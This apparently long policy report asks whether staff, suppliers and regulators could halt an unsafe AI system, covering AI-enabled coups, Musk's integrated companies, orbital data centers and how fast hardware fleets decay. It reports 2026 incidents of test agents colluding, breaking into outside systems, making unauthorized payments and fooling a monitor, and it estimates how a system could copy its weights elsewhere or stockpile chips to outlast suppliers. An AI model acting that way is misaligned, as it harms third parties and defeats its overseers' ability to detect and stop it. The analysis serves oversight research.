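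Google has published tests of how its robot models respond to harmful requests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open set of hundreds of unsafe instructions that look like ordinary requests. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. These tests measure whether a user can trick the model into causing harm, not whether the model would pursue harmful aims of its own.

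### Human staff as a check

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a long-standing limit on political power: people who seize a state have always needed the cooperation of others, including soldiers, officials and technical staff. In August 1991, a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems and robots could replace these people, a small group could act without their cooperation.

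The report names three main sources of danger. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into a model that appears to serve everyone. A few people, most likely at a developer or in a government, could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or weapons design.

The report is about people who misuse AI, but its argument also applies to unsafe autonomous operation. If a developer's leaders wanted to keep a dangerous system running, they would need engineers willing to operate it and technicians willing to maintain the hardware. A system that had escaped its developer's control would also need a way to replace failing parts, either by paying or deceiving people or by using robots.

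The number of staff matters because only one of them has to object. If each person who knows about a dangerous system would report it with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of n people reports it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each informed employee independently has a 1 percent chance of making a report, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent with 100 employees and just under 10 percent with 10. The real numbers could be lower, because colleagues influence each other and a company can hire people who agree with its leaders. But a company that cut its informed staff from 100 to 10 would probably be much less likely to face a report, even if the remaining ten were just as honest.

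Robots and software threaten different parts of this check. Robots could replace technicians, who can unplug a machine but usually don't know what the model on it is doing, while software could replace safety researchers, who may know a great deal about the model but have no access to the building. In the repeat of Project Fetch, Claude did the programmers' work, but a person still had to connect the laptop. If AI replaces workers at developers in the same order, the people who understand a dangerous system will lose their jobs before the people who can unplug it do.

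Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties. An AI workforce that refused unlawful orders could replace some of the check that human staff provide, and might be more reliable than employees who fear losing their salaries. But the developer would train that workforce, so outsiders would need enough access to confirm that it still refused such orders after each update.

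### Dissent at AI developers

Employees have sometimes changed a developer's decisions. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. But in 2025 staff protests and press reports helped prompt a review at Microsoft, which led the company to cut off services to an Israeli military unit.

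The largest staff revolt so far came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Staff had the power to stop the company, but they used it to defeat the body legally responsible for supervising the chief executive. Many also owned shares whose value depended on OpenAI's survival, so a large workforce may be a weak check on risks when its own pay depends on the company taking them.

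Resignations have mostly informed the public without stopping the work that people resigned over. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, but OpenAI kept developing its models. Another departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

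On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job.

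The public can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Companies need confidentiality rules, and safety researchers can break them, but an employer that alone decides what counts as a breach can also use those rules against staff who tell an evaluator something inconvenient. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate, since the remaining researchers now know that a dispute over what they told an outsider can get them fired. Legal protection for whistleblowers could reduce that fear, but only while developers still employ people who know enough to report.

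## SpaceX, xAI and Tesla: most layers under related ownership

The companies Elon Musk leads have moved into nearly every layer of the physical stack, while Google and OpenAI have each moved into a few. Musk's companies train models, run data centers, generate electricity, and build robots, rockets and satellites, and they now plan to manufacture chips. If integration removes outside checks, these companies should face fewer of them than any other developer.

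### Who owns what

On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, which had bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, treats both deals as transactions "between entities under common control" because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026) points out that SpaceX now owns X, the Grok models and the Colossus data centers in Memphis and Mississippi, along with its rockets and the Starlink satellite network.

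Tesla is a separate public company that makes cars, batteries and the Optimus robot, and designs its own AI chips. It owns 18.99 million SpaceX shares, which it got by investing $2 billion in xAI, according to *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (Phillips, 2026). At SpaceX's expected June listing price of $135 a share, the stake was worth about $2.6 billion, or roughly 0.15 percent of SpaceX's $1.75 trillion valuation. In 2025 SpaceX bought $144 million of goods and services from Tesla, up from $4 million the year before, and xAI bought another $506 million, as Electrek (2026) found in an earlier version of the prospectus.

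Musk is the main link between the companies. He is chief executive of both SpaceX and Tesla, but has more control over SpaceX. SpaceX has a class of shares with ten votes each, and according to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 82 percent of all votes after the listing. Other shareholders cannot remove him unless he votes for it. SpaceX is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. At Tesla, Musk holds a minority of the votes, so the other shareholders could in principle outvote him.

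### Terafab

Terafab is a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, Texas, northwest of Houston. Musk proposed it in March 2026. On June 3 the county's commissioners voted 4 to 1 for a tax abatement, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX's Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. On August 6 the governor announced a first phase costing more than $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). The grant is less than 0.2 percent of the first phase's cost, so threatening to take it back would give the state little influence.

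The plan would put logic and memory chip production, packaging and testing on one site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that SpaceX owns the land and that the first phase will probably use 14A, Intel's next manufacturing process. The chips are for Optimus, Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi and data centers in space.

The one-site design would make chips harder for outsiders to count, because the customer would own all the manufacturing, memory and packaging records that a chip registry would compare. But Intel might keep its own records if it helped run the factory, and a regulator could estimate output from Terafab's purchases of blank silicon wafers.

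SpaceX and Tesla expect to need more than a terawatt of new compute a year, measured by the power the chips draw, but have set no date for reaching that figure. If each chip accounts for 1.25 kilowatts, as OpenAI's Jalapeño does, a terawatt is 800 million chips. About 60 chips of that size fit on a wafer, so the factory would have to process some 13 million wafers a year even if every chip worked. TSMC's factories can process roughly 17 million a year, most of them on older and simpler processes. Running a terawatt of chips would take about twice the electricity the United States now uses on average, which helps explain the interest in solar power from orbit.

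The nearer dates are also ambitious. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives a target of test chips in 2027, a broader timeline to 2028, and a possible expansion to $119 billion. TSMC, which had decades of experience, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. State records cited by Manufacturing Dive give 2026 as the start of construction, but *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still called the plant "proposed" on October 7. As of early December, the companies do not seem to have announced the start of construction or an order for lithography machines.

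The partners may not be bound to each other either. In May, SpaceX told investors that Terafab was in its "very early stages" and had no agreed financial terms, according to Electrek. Moneywise reports that neither Tesla nor Intel had to go through with it, and that SpaceX had no long-term contract with any direct chip supplier. Intel has its own reason to want the deal, since it warned in July 2025 that it might abandon 14A if it could not find a large outside customer.

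SpaceX has some experience with one of the four steps, advanced packaging. It runs a packaging plant in Bastrop, Texas, and in March 2025 announced a $280 million expansion there, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To SpaceX* (2025). It has never manufactured leading-edge logic or memory.

### Data centers in orbit

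On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to one million satellites as data centers, in a project called Starmind. When IEEE Spectrum criticized the plan, about 14,500 active satellites were in orbit, two thirds of them Starlink's, according to Slashdot's *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit*.

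SpaceX's first design, AI1, has solar panels and radiators that span 70 meters. SpaceX's *Starmind* page listed 120 kilowatts for its computers on average and 150 at peak, and by September the company had raised these figures to 175 and 250, Webull reports. The original average is a little less than one rack of Nvidia's GB300 system draws. A satellite of that size could answer queries, but a large training run would need thousands of them constantly exchanging data, so the satellites are much better suited to inference.

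AI1 would orbit along the line between day and night, where it would have almost constant sunlight for power. It would send its results by laser to Starlink satellites, which would relay them to the ground.

Cooling is harder, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it, at a rate given by:

heat radiated = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the temperature is in kelvins. A panel at 60°C (333 kelvins) with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 630 watts per square meter from each side. To radiate 120 kilowatts, AI1 would need a two-sided panel of about 96 square meters. In practice it would need a larger one, because the panel also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth.

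The radiator's weight matters more than its size. SpaceX's page gives 70 kilowatts of computing per ton, so a satellite with a 150-kilowatt peak weighs about 2.1 tons. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts radiators like the International Space Station's at about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, the radiator alone would weigh 9 tons. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the radiator's weight to between 330 and 700 kilograms. Nobody has flown such panels at the scale a data center would need.

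SpaceX plans to test processors heavily on the ground rather than repair them in orbit, and Musk has said that modern GPUs are reliable once they get past early failures, according to R&D World. If 5 percent of a satellite's chips still failed each year, 77 percent would be working after five years, when they would be badly out of date anyway.

Launch capacity is the tightest limit on SpaceX's goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital compute a year, which the company told investors would take thousands of launches annually. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of Starship, its largest rocket, and Starship has reached orbit only twice, according to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026). If each of those 145 flights carried 100 tons, at 70 kilowatts per ton, they would deliver about one gigawatt a year, roughly as much as one large campus on the ground. SpaceX does not seem to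 have launched an AI1 satellite yet.

### Engineers' doubts and SpaceX's replies

Musk has predicted that AI will become cheaper in space than on Earth within two or three years. Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon University, who specializes in putting computers on satellites, called that "an optimistic interpretation" in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin competes with SpaceX, expects it to take up to 20 years. Musk has responded that the project needs no "magic" because much of the technology already exists in the newest Starlink satellites, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit*.

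The dispute is mostly about cost. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* puts launch costs at about $1,500 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 and an optimistic $100 to $200 on Starship. At 70 kilowatts per ton, each kilowatt of computing weighs about 14 kilograms, so launching it would cost about $21,000 on Falcon 9 but $1,400 to $2,900 on Starship. The Starship figure is close to the $2,000 per kilowatt for Anthropic's gas generators, so launches could become affordable if Starship meets its targets. The satellites would still be expensive, and Canales reviewed four independent models that put the full cost of orbital computing at roughly one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground.

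The engineer Andrew McCalip, quoted in Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026), thinks the economics of orbital data centers are close, and better for someone who owns both SpaceX and xAI. An ordinary AI company would pay SpaceX's profit margin on every launch, while xAI would not. Musk could also decide to run the satellites at a loss for years.

### What the FCC approved

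The FCC granted the license on November 25, 2026. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The satellites may orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers. SpaceX did not have to post a bond that it would forfeit for missing the deadlines.

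The FCC rejected petitions from Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon, which has a rival satellite network and trains AI models. (Canales used to work at Viasat.) Astronomers fear that the satellites will spoil observations, and other objectors worry about collisions and about pollution from launches and satellites burning up. SpaceX had dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering" (quoted in Center for Space Environmentalism, 2026). The FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

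The FCC was stricter about debris. Canales reports that it accepted SpaceX's plan for disposing of dead satellites only for those orbiting below 600 kilometers, while SpaceX wants to put nearly all of its satellites higher. SpaceX will therefore need further approval for most of the constellation, which the FCC can still refuse.

None of the reported conditions concerns what the satellites compute. The satellites would also need no utility, air permit or zoning decision. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes avoiding such limits on the ground as part of the plan's purpose.

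### The outsiders that remain

The table separates what SpaceX owns from what belongs to Tesla or would be shared, and from what both still buy.

| Layer | SpaceX owns | Tesla owns, or both share | Bought from others | Outsiders that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Starlink chips | Tesla's AI chips | Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia, design-software vendors |
| Logic and memory manufacturing | None yet | Terafab (planned, shares not settled) | Chips from TSMC and Samsung, memory | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASML, Texas authorities |
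| Packaging | Bastrop plant | Terafab (planned) | Packaging of Nvidia's GPUs | TSMC |
| Data centers | Colossus sites | Tesla's cluster in Austin | Servers, construction | Lenders, contractors, local governments |
| Electricity | Gas turbines | Tesla's batteries | Grid power, natural gas | Utilities, pipeline companies, air agencies |
| Robots | None | Optimus (Tesla) | Parts | Parts makers, workplace regulators, Tesla's minority shareholders |
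| Launch and satellites | Starship, Starlink, Starmind | None | Processors for AI1 | Chipmakers, the FCC, the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Money | Cash from its share sale | Tesla's cash | Loans, new share capital | Lenders, investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission |

The group still buys its most advanced chips, and even Terafab would depend on ASML and probably on Intel. AI1 also takes processors from different chipmakers, according to *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* in Tom's Hardware. Forethought expects chips to replace launches as the main limit on orbital computing once Starship flies often enough.

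Lenders have become less important, at least to SpaceX, which planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each. That is more than four times the cost of Terafab's first phase.

### More regulators than a software company

Unlike a company that only writes software, SpaceX has to deal with the FCC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It needs the FAA's approval for every Starship launch site. KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* reports that the agency cleared Kennedy Space Center early in 2026.

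The FAA also has unusually broad power to refuse a launch. Federal law allows the government to prevent a commercial launch that would jeopardize public safety, national security or foreign policy. An official could argue that this covers a satellite carrying a dangerous AI system. Nobody seems to have tried this argument, and it would not stop SpaceX from uploading a model after launch.

The public has probably learned more from disclosures required by securities law than from any technical regulator. Musk had promoted Terafab for months before SpaceX had to tell investors that its partners could withdraw. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company that misleads investors, but it has no power to judge whether a model is safe.

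US federal agencies are also customers, and provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. In theory they could make safety a condition of their contracts, but they have little leverage because they lack alternatives to SpaceX. After President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts in June 2025, officials reviewed them and concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to end, the Wall Street Journal reported.

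### One person across the layers

Musk can decide some questions alone that separate companies would have to negotiate. In June 2024, CNBC reported on emails in which Nvidia staff wrote that Musk had redirected 12,000 GPUs from Tesla to X, which was then working closely with xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on. Tesla's shareholders learned of the change because an outside chip seller had written it down. If both companies got their chips from Terafab, Musk could make the same decision and no outside seller would have a record of it.

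This kind of control could help in an emergency. If Grok began operating dangerously in data centers, robots and satellites at once, Musk could order all of them to stop without negotiating with anyone. But if he wanted Grok to keep running, the managers of each layer would answer to him, and he would probably replace any who refused to comply.

Outsiders can sometimes use common control as leverage. A government with no leverage over an AI model may have some over a sister company's satellite dishes or cars. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge froze Starlink's local assets to collect fines from X, although X and SpaceX were then separate companies with different investors. X complied and was back online in Brazil by October.

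Musk's decisions now have to pass between two separate companies mainly when they involve Tesla. Tesla's directors owe their duties to its shareholders, most of whom gain nothing if Tesla sells chips or robots to SpaceX too cheaply. Those shareholders have been a weaker check since May 2025, when Tesla used a new Texas law to stop anyone with less than 3 percent of its stock from suing directors on the company's behalf. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 3 percent stake is worth $30 billion. A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would end this separation, and the two would no longer have to report what they buy from each other.

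## Would an unsafe system keep running if its suppliers withdrew?

If all of a data center's outside suppliers withdrew on the same day, its power could fail within hours, but most of its chips would probably still work a year later. How much a supplier's refusal is worth therefore depends on how soon it would take effect. The full delay has three parts:

time to halt = time to notice + time to decide + time for the withdrawal to work

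The table estimates only the last part, for a large US data center whose operator wants to keep it running. In each row, the named supplier withdraws and the others continue to supply the data center. The figures are rough and depend on the assumptions shown.

| Supplier that withdraws | Capacity starts to fall after | Capacity halves after | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Minutes | Minutes | No copy of the model elsewhere |
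| Gas pipeline, at an off-grid site | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | No stored fuel |
| Utility and diesel suppliers | 2 days | 2 days | Generators for the full load, fuel for 48 hours |
| Maintenance staff | Days to weeks | 1 to 3 years | Cooling keeps working, nobody replaces failed parts |
| Makers of spare parts | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 years | A stock of 5 percent |
| Chip sellers | About 7 months | 7 to 8 years | A stock of 5 percent, chips fail at a constant rate |

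### Hosting, power and staff

A hosting company can end a customer's access within minutes, but the customer, or the system itself, may already have copied the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer that in about 13 minutes, and one server with eight recent accelerators has enough memory to run it. A day's notice from the provider would therefore leave ample time for a move. Cutting off access would still greatly limit what the system could do, because one copy on one server can do far less than a fleet of servers.

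When a utility disconnects a data center, batteries take over at once and diesel generators usually start within a minute. Data centers are commonly designed to store two days of fuel. A one-gigawatt site would need about 400 tanker trucks of fuel to run that long, so the largest sites may well store less. The operator could make two days of fuel last about 20 days by running only a tenth of its machines, if cooling fell in proportion. It could also buy more fuel unless the distributors refused too, and there are many of them.

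A site that burns pipeline gas and has no grid connection could stop sooner than one on the grid, because its engines fail soon after the gas pressure drops. A developer that leaves the grid for pipeline gas replaces a power supply backed by diesel with one that may have no backup.

Solar power is different because no company delivers the fuel. At Google's Quantum project, the 1.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries could supply about 93 megawatts through 14 hours of darkness and weak sun. On clear days the panels could supply the same amount while recharging the batteries. That is enough power to run about 74,000 chips around the clock, at 1.25 kilowatts each, with no outside energy supplier. Cloudy weeks would reduce this number, as would battery wear after some years.

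The effect of losing staff is harder to assess. Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, only three of which needed significant manual intervention, because software restarted the job after the others. People still had to replace the broken hardware. Microsoft tested an unattended data center from 2018 to 2020 by leaving 864 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. They failed at one eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land. But the container held nitrogen instead of air, and ordinary servers give off much less heat than accelerators do. Without technicians, cooling would probably be the first thing to fail at an AI data center, because a leak or a failed pump could shut down a whole row of racks within minutes.

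### How fast a fleet shrinks without new chips

Meta's count also gives a starting point for chips. Its 16,384 Nvidia GPUs had 148 faults in the GPU itself and 72 in GPU memory. If Meta had repaired and replaced nothing:

faults in 54 days = (148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 = 1.34 percent

faults in a year = 1.34 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1 percent

share left after two years = (1 − 0.091)² = 83 percent

Meta's report lists 419 unexpected interruptions in all, including software bugs and bad cables, which comes to 17 percent per GPU per year. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. That is 17,520 failures a year, or 17.5 percent per GPU, so the two figures agree. (The estimate may rest partly on Meta's data.)

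The 9 percent figure could be too high, because some GPUs work again after a restart, or it could be too low for other sites. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures while a model is serving users, reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. IBM's figure seems to cover hardware in general, not just accelerators. If every such failure were permanent, the fleet would shrink much faster than the 9 percent figure implies.

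| Failure rate | Left after one year | Left after two years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 percent a year (Meta, GPUs) | 91% | 83% | 7.3 years |
| 2 percent a month (IBM, low) | 78% | 62% | 2.9 years |
| 5 percent a month (IBM, high) | 54% | 29% | 1.1 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since technicians could salvage working parts from broken servers. All three rows assume a constant failure rate, but chips may fail more often as they age.

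The data also conflict on which parts fail. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from a system called Delta. On Delta, GPU memory ran more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, whereas memory caused a third of the GPU faults that Meta counted. Cui projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to work around failures. At Meta's failure rate, 5 percent in spare chips would cover replacements for nearly seven months, and 20 percent would cover them for more than two years.

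Training would suffer before inference. A large training job ties thousands of chips together, so one failure can stop all of them. *ReviveMoE* mentions that dealing with failures took up 56 percent of the training time for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model. When a model is answering queries, a failure in one group of machines usually affects only the copy running on that group.

An embargo would mostly limit growth. A developer that had planned to double its fleet every year would have 83 percent of its original chips after two years instead of four times as many. But better software could make up for the missing chips. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. After two doublings, the remaining 83 percent could do 3.3 times as much work as the original fleet, and even the 29 percent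 left at IBM's higher rate could do slightly more than the original fleet. So if somebody, or the AI system itself, keeps improving the software, a dangerous system could be more productive two years into a chip embargo than when the embargo began.

### Who found the incidents of 2026

A utility can cut power in seconds, but someone first has to tell it that an AI system is misbehaving. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 give some idea of how long that warning might take to arrive.

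The best-documented case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May 12, when AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on an internal server. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

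Hugging Face noticed the incident within five days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected it. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were involved. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

During this incident, suppliers refused service to the victim, Hugging Face. When it tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and a chip seller or utility would have even less information with which to do so.

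OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The earliest case was from April. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, and then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, as it explained in a fuller assessment in September.

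| Incident | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | An OpenAI team, which did not escalate it effectively | About two weeks |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Up to five days |
| The same intrusion | OpenAI | Eight days |
| Unauthorized cryptocurrency payment by an OpenAI model | OpenAI | More than two months |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | Anthropic | Up to about three months |
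| Fourth intrusion by a Claude model | Anthropic | About seven months |

The payment is one of 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some on US government websites. The company says these cases had minimal effects.

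Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history of a dormant German software wiki and revealed about 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that no US law required it to.

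The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a further incident in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* says that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

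None of these accounts mentions a chip, cloud or power supplier detecting an incident or withdrawing service to stop one. OpenAI's report mentions a cloud platform, Modal, but only because agents took over a customer's application there. Suppliers probably saw nothing unusual, because the agents were running in tests that the developers had started, on machines that were expected to be busy. However, a supplier might have noticed something and told the developer privately.

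AISI's case is the most encouraging for hosting companies. "Unusual data transfers" leaving its systems alerted AISI on July 28, and a hosting company could also see such transfers.

The quickest outside response came from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. About an hour after Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package, PyPI's security systems automatically removed it, but 15 real systems had run it by then. PyPI could act because the model had tried to use it, though it supplied nothing to Anthropic's data centers.

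How quickly a supplier's withdrawal takes effect matters because the Claude runs lasted only about 10 to 34 hours. A data center with two days of diesel could have finished any of them even if its utility had cut the power in the first minute.

A developer's own monitoring can be much faster. OpenAI found that its system for reading agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI had not been running it on those tests. Such monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic tested a new one on the transcript that most worried the company, and the monitor missed the problem because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

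### The industrial explosion

All the cut-off times above assume that an AI system needs other people's factories. Davidson and Hadshar's essay describes how that dependence could end through an "industrial explosion", meaning rapid growth in physical production once AI and robots can produce more robots and the factories that make them. They call the essay a rough research note and are tentative about its numbers.

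In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch through phones or other sensors, advise each worker in real time and reorganize whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of 2 from better individual work, 3 from better-run firms, and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. Robots then gradually take over the physical work until they can build robots and factories without people. This stage matters most for suppliers. In the last stage, extremely small machines build things much faster.

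The essay estimates the first doubling time of the robot population in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay says billions, evidently a slip). If all that output went into new capital:

doubling time = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this time by a factor of 2 to 4. They also account for labor costs and construction delays, which lengthen it, and for factories running day and night, which shortens it. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

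The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. That price is for robots built in existing factories. If new factories had to be built, the payback time would rise to between one and two years, but using cheap AI labor in place of engineers and managers would bring it back to about a year.

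The essay's main text therefore gives an estimate of roughly a year, although its appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Suppose robots follow that pattern, the first doublings take a year each, and there are 100,000 humanoids at the start. Seven doublings would produce 12.8 million, about as many as the people who work in US manufacturing:

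3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 4.75 years

If the first doublings took three years each, the same growth would take more than 14 years. The conclusion depends heavily on how long those doublings take, which nobody has measured.

The value of all manufacturing output is also a generous measure, because much of that output is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories, and because it leaves out the mines, power plants and ports that would also have to grow.

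### What a closed production loop would need

If one controller ran all the mines, chip plants, power stations and robot factories needed to maintain and expand the whole system, no outside supplier could stop it by refusing to sell. Governments could still use force or seize property, but they would face a controller with a working industrial base.

A system might escape its suppliers' leverage well before it could make everything it needs, by stockpiling some inputs. If an input accounts for 0.1 percent of yearly costs, a ten-year supply costs only 1 percent of one year's budget. Gallium would be easy to store, but some chemicals used in chipmaking expire within months, and services such as visits from ASML engineers cannot be stockpiled.

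Chips can be stockpiled too. At Meta's failure rate, a fleet shrinks to 39 percent of its original size in ten years. An operator that began with 2.6 times as many chips as it needed could keep a system at full strength for a decade without new chips. Keeping a system running depends much less on industry than expanding it does.

The most concrete objection to an early closed loop is the number of specialized suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines contain more than 100,000 parts from a very large network of firms, so a robot economy that could make 99.9 percent of them would still lack more than 100. Needing only a few chips doesn't reduce the number of suppliers much. A fleet of 100,000 chips that loses 9 percent a year could be replenished with about 150 leading-edge wafers a year, but making those takes almost the whole supply chain that makes millions. Even SpaceX and Tesla's planned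 Terafab would leave most of that chain to other companies.

A defender of the argument could reply that the loop doesn't have to copy today's economy. It could use older, simpler chips, and many AI engineers could work on the missing parts at once. This is plausible for many parts, but simpler chips would need more electricity for the same work, so the loop would need more power plants.

Factories also take time to build. Davidson and Hadshar accept that a new one now takes one to two years, and they expect people and existing factories to do much of the early work. Even an unusually fast wartime project took about three years. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and, with the government removing obstacles, reached a rate of about one aircraft an hour in 1944.

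The time physical experiments take is another limit. Jalapeño's first samples apparently took about six months to come back from the factory, so a team that needed each result before its next attempt would get about two attempts a year, however quickly it could think. AI could choose better experiments, run many in parallel and simulate some of them, but parallel work helps least when each step depends on the last, as it often does when engineers are developing a new manufacturing process.

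Law and property rights might slow the process most in its early stages. Owners of the land, ore and water that the factories would need could refuse to sell, and officials could refuse permits. But a company or government running the robots could legally own these resources itself, and officials who feared falling behind a rival country might approve whatever it asked for. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage.

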